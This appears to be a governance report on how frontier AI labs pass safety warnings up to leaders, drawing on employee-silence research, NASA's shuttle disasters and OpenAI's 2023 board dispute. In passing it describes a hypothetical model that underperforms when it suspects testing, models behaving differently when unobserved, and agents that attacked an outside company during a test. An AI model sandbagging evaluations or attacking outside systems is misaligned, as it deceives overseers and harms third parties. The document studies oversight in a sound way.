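# Improving decisions about risky development inside AI labs without new law

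## How AI labs decide on risky development, and where information is lost

A few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Their newest models write software, carry out research and find weaknesses in computer systems. The labs themselves regard some of these abilities as dangerous because a model might help someone build a weapon or break into industrial systems, or might act against its developers' instructions. A lab's leadership (its chief executive, senior executives and board of directors) mostly decides whether to train, use or release such a model, and can start, stop or delay a project.

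Leaders rarely run the tests themselves, so they rely on engineers, security staff, safety researchers and sometimes outsiders to tell them how dangerous a model is. A good decision therefore requires both accurate information and the willingness to act on it, and a lab can lack either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they will hold a model back "when something looks wrong". He has an interest in this argument, which is also his case for having founded the company, but at any lab someone has to notice that something looks wrong and then stop.

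### The decisions and who takes them

A model passes through several stages. In pre-training it learns from a very large body of text and other data. In a later reinforcement learning (RL) run, developers reward it for completing tasks. The lab may then use the model inside the company (internal deployment), often before public release, which is the last stage. Leadership can proceed or pause at each stage.

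Staff use evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to inform these decisions. Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Some labs also write a risk report, which assesses the danger from their models and gives the evidence and reasoning for that assessment. Anthropic made these reports part of its framework in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A lab may remove information from such a document before publishing it (redaction), so the public and the board may read different versions.

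OpenAI moves a model from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes each move conditional on a safety review. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The advisory group and the board committee still appear in the company's November description of its process. However, OpenAI writes there only that it "may" take its determinations to the advisory group, so it is unclear which ones the group sees.

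On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not begin pre-training its next model until January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that he called the step proactive and denied that an incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Outside the executive team, the company has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake and elect part of the board. The trust receives regular briefings and, according to Anthropic, has been able since April 2026 to request outside review of risk reports and approve the reviewers. These powers help the trust get information but do not let it stop a training run.

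Decisions made before release have become more important. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during an internal test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and early evidence about a model still in development as reasons for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. A review that begins when a product is ready to ship is too late to address either problem.

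### What a lab can change without a new law

A non-policy intervention is a change that a company, its staff, its investors or outside organisations can make without a new law or regulation. A lab can set up internal audit, a unit that checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board rather than to management. It can write rules for escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. It can host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the lab with access close to an employee's. Some of these measures have since been written into law. GovAI describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Californian law and the European code of practice.

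### One warning, five steps

In a hypothetical case, a tester runs a new model through an evaluation of biological knowledge and sees in the logs that it gives worse answers whenever its written reasoning mentions that it is probably being tested. If the pattern is real, the model's low score is very weak evidence that it lacks dangerous knowledge. For the pattern to influence the release decision, somebody has to notice it, record it, understand what it implies and pass it up to a person with authority, who then has to act on it.

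All five steps can fail without anyone behaving badly. Noticing fails when there are too many alerts. If automated monitors flag 400 transcripts a day and nearly all of them are harmless, the tester learns to skim and misses the rare one that matters. Recording fails when someone mentions a problem in a chat thread instead of logging it with an owner and a date. Two colleagues might agree that a pattern looks strange and both intend to look into it, but a week later they are testing a newer version of the model and neither has done so.

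A lab can fail to understand a risk when the relevant knowledge is split between teams. A tester may know that a model gave odd answers on a test, while another team knows that the whole case for release rests on the test score, and nobody knows both. People disagree about how a lab should arrange its specialists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the disbanding in July 2026 of the OpenAI team that assessed catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whoever is right, labs in general face a trade-off. Specialists spread across other teams see more of the daily work, while a single team can more easily combine what its members know.

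Staff may not pass a warning up when they fear the consequences for whoever raises it. For example, a tester might stay quiet because their manager has promised a release date and the last person who questioned a date did not get the next interesting project. When a warning is passed up, executives often fail to act on it because a summary has left out the uncertainty. A tester may write that nobody should trust a model's score on a biological risk test. The team lead shortens this to "some concerns about test validity", and the slide for the executive reads "biological risk: low". The executive then approves the release without learning that the test is unreliable, even though the warning was formally passed up.

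Nobody has measured how often each step works in a lab, so these numbers are only an illustration. If each of the five steps succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the warning gets through with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%.

If an outside evaluator examines the same model and reports through a second channel, with no step in common, the warning fails only if both channels fail. It then gets through with probability 1 − (1 − 0.8^5)^2, or about 55%. If both channels end with the same executive, however, they share the last two steps. The chance that at least one channel carries the warning through noticing, recording and understanding is 1 − (1 − 0.8^3)^2, or about 76%. The warning must then pass both shared steps, so its overall chance of getting through is 0.76 × 0.8^2, or about 49%.

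| Number of channels | All five steps separate | Last two steps shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 55% | 49% |
| 3 | 70% | 57% |
| 10 | 98% | 64% |

With two channels, the gap is only six points, but it widens as channels are added because the shared steps cap the chance of information getting through at 0.8^2, or 64%. Three separate channels do better than any number that end with the same person. A lab that opens a hotline, an advisory group and a staff survey, but has all of them report to one vice-president, therefore gets less protection than three separate channels would provide. Improving the shared steps would help more than adding another channel. With two channels, raising both shared steps from 0.8 to 0.9 brings the chance to 62%, compared with 57% for adding a third channel.

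The position of the shared steps in the chain doesn't affect the arithmetic. Two reviewers who both work from a single report written by the company share the noticing and recording steps, so the figure for them is also 49%, even if they are independent in every other respect.

The model overstates the benefit of a second channel because failures are correlated. An ambiguous warning is hard to notice, hard to understand and easy to dismiss, whichever channel carries it. The model also leaves out false alarms. Every new channel adds some, and a leader who receives more of them may stop reading closely, which lowers the probability of success at the step that all the channels share.

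### Why staff keep bad news to themselves

Around 1970, psychologists described a "mum effect", a general reluctance to deliver bad news, and several studies from the same period found that subordinates tone down negative information when reporting to a superior. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews this work and notes that employees seem to filter most when they want promotion and distrust their supervisor, though the evidence is inconsistent.

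For their own study they interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they considered important, and only 51% felt generally comfortable speaking up in their current organisation. Asked why they had kept quiet, 12 (30%) mentioned fear of a negative label such as "troublemaker", 11 (27.5%) damage to relationships they depended on, 10 (25%) the feeling that speaking up would change nothing, and 9 (22.5%) retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion. These counts are too close for the ranking to mean much. But because retaliation was one reason among several, a lab's rule against it would leave the others in place, above all the belief that speaking up is pointless.

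The 85% is not the share of safety warnings that go missing. Milliken and colleagues recruited from four part-time business classes at one university and told the students beforehand what the study was about, which may have attracted people with an experience to report. Keeping quiet once was enough to be counted, and many of the issues had little to do with safety. The most common was the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5%), and pay was also common (27.5%). Some issues were closer to safety, such as one described by a man at a non-profit organisation, who said staff generally kept quiet to project directors about holes in the research process. That is roughly the position of the tester with the odd logs.

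In the interviews, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet believed that colleagues knew of the same issue and were just as uncomfortable raising it, and several had learned to stay silent by watching what happened to others. If a lab executive brushes aside one warning, the people who saw it happen may not send the next one. Because the last step in the chain affects the earlier ones, a lab with a poor record of listening will do worse than independent probabilities predict.

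NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a later study by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, which used a laboratory experiment followed by two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. The study found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence. IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*, a summary of the same research, reports that the effect was weaker when employees regarded their supervisor as open to input. That is encouraging, since a manager's openness takes few resources and needs no law. It is less certain that the finding applies to AI labs. A researcher whom three competitors would like to hire may feel less powerless than a junior nurse, but may also have more money tied up in the company's success.

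### Ignorance, misjudgement and incentive

A lab's leaders may release a model they should have held back because a warning never reached them, or because they had the facts and weighed them badly, for instance by treating a test that found no danger as proof that there was none. Better records, protected channels for staff to raise concerns, and evaluators with real access can help leaders get the facts. To reduce misjudgement, an outside reviewer can look for gaps in a risk report, forecasters can estimate the probability of a harm described as "unlikely", and leaders can decide, before seeing any test results, which results would stop a release.

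The third possibility is that leaders knew the danger, weighed it about right and went ahead because they had too much to lose by stopping. This is an incentive problem, so another report will not help much. Measures that change what leaders stand to lose, or who makes the decision, are more suitable. Examples include a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, a board able and willing to overrule the chief executive, staff who refuse to do the work, or an agreement with competitors to slow down together.

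Some evidence suggests that incentives matter a good deal at present. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios story, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that researchers and executives at the two labs disagree over whether to continue developing the most advanced models, and that management is focused on keeping its place in the race. The labs' leaders would surely describe their motives differently, but if the account is roughly right, the concern has already reached them. Amodei himself calls the race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real". Anthropic's delay shows that leaders will sometimes slow down despite the cost. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. The article puts the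 postponement at six weeks, which is little evidence of what a lab would do if safety required a year.

The three failures are hard to tell apart from outside a lab. A useful test is whether the lab's leaders would have decided differently if they had known the missing fact. This test can mislead, because leaders under commercial pressure may ask fewer questions, which makes an incentive problem look like ignorance. A new reporting channel can still do some good in such a lab if it keeps a dated record and sends a copy to the board, so that nobody can later claim not to have known.

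## NASA's shuttle accidents: engineers' warnings and the managers who decided

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, had recommended against launching in the cold. President Reagan appointed the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, to investigate. In its 1986 report, the commission reconstructed the decision to launch almost hour by hour from the testimony of the people who took part.

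### What the engineers knew

Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between each booster's segments. From December 1982 NASA classed them as "Criticality 1", which meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle and that they had no backup. Gas still got past the first ring on several flights. The worst case was in January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly inspected the hardware afterwards and found jet-black grease between the two rings. He concluded that cold rubber was too stiff to close the gap in time.

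Later that year, after a flight damaged a secondary ring, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row. Neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, knew about the constraint or the waivers. Aldrich testified that Marshall didn't class the erosion of the rings as an anomaly, so it never entered the tracking system that would have brought it to his office.

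### The evening of 27 January

The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). At 5:45 pm Thiokol told Marshall's managers by telephone that it was worried about the seals. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and suggested informing Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that he had made the decision not to pass the matter up.

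A longer call began at 8:45 pm. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the seals reached 53°F, because nobody had data from anything colder. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed the seals on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, but he couldn't, although he had been trying to get the data since October.

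Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. One engineer, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs. Both stopped when they saw that they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers then made the decision among themselves. Their technical case was that the rings had still sealed in tests with large pieces cut out of them, and they expected the second ring to hold if the first did not. At about 11 pm Thiokol recommended launching, and nobody spoke up when Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed.

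The participants disagree about who caused the reversal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that the company "was directed to reassess all the data". Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol itself had asked for the break. The Commission found that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer.

Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ships that were supposed to recover the boosters from rough seas but did not mention the seals. Mulloy said afterwards that the dispute belonged to his level of management and had been resolved there.

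| Official | Position | Knowledge of the dispute before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Mulloy | Booster manager, Marshall | Took part and argued against Thiokol's first recommendation |
| Reinartz | Shuttle projects manager, Marshall | Took part and decided not to pass it up |
| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | Heard that some at Thiokol had objected and that the matter was settled |
| Aldrich | Shuttle programme manager | None |
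| Gene Thomas | Launch director | None |
| Moore | Head of space flight, NASA headquarters | None |

The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the people who made the final decision would have launched if they had known all the facts. Thomas testified that he would not have, though an official could hardly have said anything else after seven deaths. But on the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told Aldrich directly that it could not assure him a launch was safe with so much ice on the pad. Aldrich took this as a reservation rather than an objection and proceeded. The ice played no part in the accident, and the Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. Still, Aldrich might also have proceeded after a warning about the seals if it had been similarly hedged.

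### Having to prove that it would fail

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show NASA that its part of the shuttle was ready. On the evening of 27 January, the engineers were instead trying to show that it was not ready. Lund told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and said he noticed the reversal only several days later.

The burden of proof matters more when less is known, and it decided the outcome here because the evidence was too thin to prove anything. Suppose the engineers had put the chance of a seal failing in the cold somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, and everyone had agreed that more than 1% was too much. (These numbers are invented; nobody had any that evening.) Nobody could have shown whether the risk was above or below 1%. The shuttle would have stayed on the ground if a launch required proof of safety, and flown if a delay required proof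 of danger.

A lab can make the same switch without noticing. The tester in the earlier example, whose model does worse whenever it seems to recognise a test, cannot prove that the model is dangerous. But if the release manager asks instead whether the test shows that the model is safe, the tester can answer that it doesn't. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to release the model, and a rule that work pauses after an alert, such as OpenAI's, puts it on those who want to continue.

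A written rule is not enough. NASA's procedure already required contractors to certify in writing that their hardware was ready to fly, and Thiokol sent a signed page the evening before Challenger's launch. But nobody on that evening's call had the job of noticing that the engineers were now being asked to prove the launch unsafe rather than safe.

### Did the managers gamble?

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed either to tell senior officials or to act. The Commission's chapter on the joint's history says that managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". Many readers have taken this to mean that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives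 to protect the schedule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that reading in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had honestly come to believe, by small steps, that the damage was acceptable. The original design allowed for no erosion of the rings. When some appeared, the engineers analysed it and calculated that there was still a margin, and the flights continued. Slightly more damage on a later flight then looked normal compared with the last. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly accept a departure from their own standard until it becomes the standard. In her account, the waivers that look like rule-breaking to outsiders were routine NASA procedure.

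The Commission's own evidence supports Vaughan more than its conclusions do. The Commission reports that Thiokol's management and Marshall's project managers did not think the erosion was critical and believed there was ample margin. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the temperature range they had data for. Vaughan's account fits the final evening less well, when experienced engineers told the managers plainly that they were leaving that range. By then Mulloy was complaining that a 53°F limit might mean no launch until April. He says people have quoted this remark out of context, but it is hard to read it as unrelated to the schedule.

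The two accounts lead to different remedies. If managers gambled, NASA needed different managers, or managers with less to gain from flying on time. If they had come to see the damage as normal, equally honest replacements would have made the same mistake, so NASA needed people from outside the project to compare each new result with the original standard rather than with the last flight.

### The first reforms, and Columbia

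NASA took 32 months to redesign the joint and fly again. It moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters, appointed new directors at three centers, and set up a headquarters safety office. The Rogers Commission had wanted this office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA didn't grant that authority. Each center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director.

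Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 81 seconds into the flight, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank struck the left wing, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes three requests that engineers made during the flight for photographs of the wing.

The analysts who reviewed the launch film asked for pictures on the second day of the flight. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers assessing the damage, had a further reason to want them. Their computer model had been tested only on fragments of up to 3 cubic inches, and they estimated that this one was about 1,200. The model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tile. The engineers discounted that result because the model had overstated damage in tests, but they could not be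 sure without knowing exactly where the foam had hit. A manager at the contractor passed on their concern by telephone. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team, also e-mailed his own engineering directorate to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

Two NASA managers approached the Defense Department about taking the pictures, one on 21 January and the other the next morning. Linda Ham, who chaired the team in charge of the mission, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for them. She asked several managers, who knew of none, but not the team analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of the second approach. The engineers thought NASA had refused their own request, though the withdrawal was partly a response to someone else's.

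A manager at the contractor told the team's other chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. They needed photographs to find out how bad the damage was, but no one would take any until they had shown that it was bad. In another e-mail, Rocha called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned the NASA posters telling staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

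Managers' lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that all the key managers asked the right question, whether this strike had enough energy to cause a burn-through, but did little to answer it. Ham believed that nothing could be done for the crew in any case, though NASA later worked out for the board that a rescue by a second shuttle might have been feasible. The next flight, which Ham was about to help run, also depended on the reasoning officials had used one mission earlier to accept foam loss as a tolerable risk. Ham privately called that reasoning "lousy", and if it was rejected, the flight would have to wait.

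The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the old practices had returned by the eve of the Columbia accident, including a silent safety programme, schedule pressure and too little concern about departures from expected performance. NASA had changed its structure and many of the people in charge, but not its habits. This favours the explanation given by Vaughan, whom the board invited to one of its hearings. Incentives may also have been a cause, since the shuttle's budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade while the launch schedule continued. In *History As Cause*, the chapter comparing the two accidents, the board holds individuals accountable but says that resignations and transfers alone cannot solve NASA's problems.

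### A second signature and a right to dissent

The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority, a group of engineers with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would control the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. NASA built a version of this in stages from 2005, with engineering and safety specialists who report to someone outside the project. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times by himself.

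NASA also wrote a procedure for formal dissent into its project rules. An employee who disagrees with a decision can have the facts and both positions written down and taken to the next level of management, and if necessary up to the head of the agency. In 2003 Rocha would have had to go around his superiors to do that. The procedure still depends on someone using it, and Boisjoly might not have. He testified that he had had his say and that the decision then belonged to management.

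The best evidence that new rules on dissent had an effect comes from 2006. Before the second flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally recommended against launching because parts of the tank could still shed foam. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. O'Connor had held the same post in 2003, when he deferred to the shuttle's managers over the photographs of Columbia. This time Griffin, who had final authority, heard the objection in full and took responsibility for rejecting it. But the memory of Columbia might have made O'Connor bolder even without new rules. The episode also shows that a leader can still overrule objections raised through a dissent procedure.

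The shuttle's later safety record is much weaker evidence. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without a loss before it retired in 2011. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and even if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (111/113)^22, or about 68%.

### What carries over to AI labs

Two of these failures could also happen in an AI lab. Marshall's managers settled a serious dispute at their own level and treated it as closed, which a research team can do just as easily. The way a problem is classified can also determine who hears about it. O-ring erosion was classed as "not an anomaly", and a lab that files strange model behaviour under "known quirks" will lose sight of it in the same way. An independent authority over waivers would also work well in a lab, provided the lab has written requirements specific enough for someone to notice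 a departure.

Most of the differences make things harder for a lab. Thiokol's engineers could point to a particular ring, a mechanism and a temperature. A safety researcher who worries that a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it has no physical evidence such as soot, and often cannot name a threshold as definite as 53°F. NASA also learned what it did from public investigators, who questioned everyone involved and published the answers, whereas a lab can investigate itself and keep the result private. Finally, NASA's managers felt enough pressure from their own timetable to override their engineers, even though no rival was about to launch a competing shuttle, and a lab has competitors too.

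Labs have the advantage that they can usually stop using a model or restore an earlier version, while Ham thought she had no options once Columbia was in orbit. Managers who believe nothing can be done have little reason to look for damage, so managers at a lab that has planned how to pause are more likely to want to know whether they should.

Raymond Arnold, who works for the small organisation that runs an online forum on AI risk, argued in 2023 that labs underestimate how difficult it is to be ready to stop. He was examining a plan, favoured in some form by several labs, to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe and to stop if that fails. Even if the technique works, he wrote, the company must be able to pause indefinitely, and everyone with influence over the project must regard being ready to stop as a main part of their job. He gave practical reasons to doubt that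 this happens by default. The signs that it is time to stop are subtle, and easy to miss when noticing them would upset a major plan. Managers find it awkward to leave people with nothing to do, and staff who see a pause coming fear for their jobs. Researchers who disagree with the pause can take what they know to a less careful company. Arnold concluded that organisational readiness had to be among a lab's top three priorities, and thought the labs were treating it as one of their top seven.

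As evidence of how long such a change takes, he cited a hospital group in Iowa that reported far fewer serious safety events after about eight years of effort. He admitted he didn't know exactly what the group's measure counted. Hospitals also get quick, unmistakable feedback on their errors, which labs often don't.

Some of the replies were more pessimistic than Arnold. One reader argued that an organisation has only one real top priority, so ranking third is no better than not being a priority at all. Another predicted that any company with a strong safety culture would turn out to have a regulator behind it, and that self-regulation by AI companies was probably futile. NASA's history gives this some support, since both rounds of reform followed a disaster and an outside inquiry. It doesn't show that internal measures are useless, because the technical authority and the dissent procedure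 are internal measures, though NASA needed outside pressure to adopt them.

Other readers suggested better models. Companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars often have a separate verification team, sometimes larger than the design team, which they reward for finding as many important faults as possible. This addresses the problem Boisjoly faced, because the team has the time and money to collect the missing data before the night of the decision. Another proposal was stop-work authority, which some industries give to every employee. Arnold called this his dream but thought the labs were several steps away from it. It would require a far larger commitment from a company than Anthropic's postponement did, because any engineer could stop a project until their question was answered.

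## OpenAI's board in 2023 and the proposal for internal audit

In 2023, OpenAI's directors came to believe that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was keeping information from them, much as NASA's project managers had kept a dispute from the officials above them. On 17 November they dismissed him, announcing that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" and that this had hindered the board in its duties, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned. On 21 November, after an outcry among staff, OpenAI decided to take both men back.

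Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) explains that OpenAI began as a non-profit and that a non-profit board still controlled the business. The directors' duty was to the mission of building AI safely, not to investors. Three of the six directors were executives: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work at the company, and they gained a majority when Sutskever sided with them.

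Most of what the public knows about the dismissal comes from the participants. Some of them testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against Altman and OpenAI. Very few of the underlying documents are public.

### What the directors say they were not told

In a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation whenever the board raised a concern, and that after years of this the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). She also said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In video testimony for the trial in May 2026, she described a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight rather than a single cause, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

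The allegations that matter most for safety concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up to review models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders. The committee's records could confirm or refute it.

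The best-supported allegation is that Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on users in India, through its search engine Bing, before the committee had approved it. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied the test, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described the same episode in court, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

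What Altman knew about the test, and when, is much less certain. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal memos. In that account, McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. But the same article states that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time. Altman may therefore not have known about the test when the board met, but if he did, he left out something the directors plainly needed.

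Two complaints had less to do with safety. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner also alleged that he lied to other directors to get her off the board, after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever testified that he thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that at one point he supported removing her. Altman was therefore not alone in objecting to the paper, but that doesn't settle whether he misled anyone.

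### A memo with one main source

Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, reproduced as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that he had discussed his concerns with the outside directors and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots he collected came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

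One part of the memo concerned whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the safety board. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior colleague who dealt with legal matters. Murati later said in a video deposition that Altman had incorrectly told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite".

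Sutskever never asked Kwon. He also didn't speak to the other colleagues whose experiences he described at second hand, and said that it had not occurred to him to do so. He suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain people, but he didn't know whether they had. In 2025, he said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He also said that in 2023 he had thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed such a review, but only at second hand. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

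The memo and Murati's testimony are therefore nearly a single piece of evidence, so their agreement adds less than it appears to. Murati's first-hand account of what Altman told her is valuable, but only Altman and Kwon know what they said to each other. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal, but when he testified he still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, which gave him some reason to be lenient toward it.

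His secrecy partly explains why nobody checked. He was worried about leaks, so he used e-mail that disappears after reading. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Any question to Kwon might have reached Altman within the hour. The directors had nobody who could ask the legal department about a safety approval as a matter of routine, without revealing that the chief executive's job was at stake.

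### The replies and the law firm's review

Altman disputes the description of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court in May 2026, as Ortutay and O'Brien report. In an April 2026 blog post, he acknowledged mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the 2023 dispute, according to AI Directory. When Toner spoke out in 2024, the new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded that the company was disappointed she kept returning to the subject. Taylor pointed to an outside review that found the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security, Gupta reports in Entrepreneur.

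The law firm WilmerHale conducted that review for a committee of the new board. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that their public statement accurately gave their reasons. It also found that they had hurried, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever agreed in his deposition that the process was rushed, and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

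Toner complained that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. A director can hold that view without believing that any particular product is dangerous, so WilmerHale's conclusion about product safety contradicts her less directly than Taylor implied. The finding that the directors stated their reasons accurately means that they did act because they had stopped trusting Altman, but it doesn't establish that those reasons were sound.

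Outsiders can't check WilmerHale's reasoning. The summary attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust but doesn't describe the incidents that caused it, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claims about the safety board. Sources also disagree about whether a full report exists. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted one and that OpenAI had not published it, but Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, states that the investigation never produced a written report.

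| Claim | Type of evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval | Court testimony, and Microsoft's reversal of its denial | Well supported |
| Altman knew of the test and kept it from the board | Press accounts based on insiders and memos | Unclear |
| The safety board approved one GPT-4 enhancement, not three | Insiders' accounts in a book | Records not public |
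| Altman misreported the lawyers' view on skipping review | Murati's testimony, screenshots she supplied | Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty |
| The directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman | WilmerHale's published summary, Toner's testimony | Agreed by both sides |

### Why a board needs a second source

Whoever is right about Altman, the outside directors had few good ways of finding out. They had other jobs, and Sutskever recalled dealing with Toner and McCauley only infrequently before the autumn of 2023. What they knew about safety reviews came mainly from Altman, who was accountable to them for those reviews, so it was hard for them to check what he said. McCauley learned about the Indian test because somebody happened to mention it.

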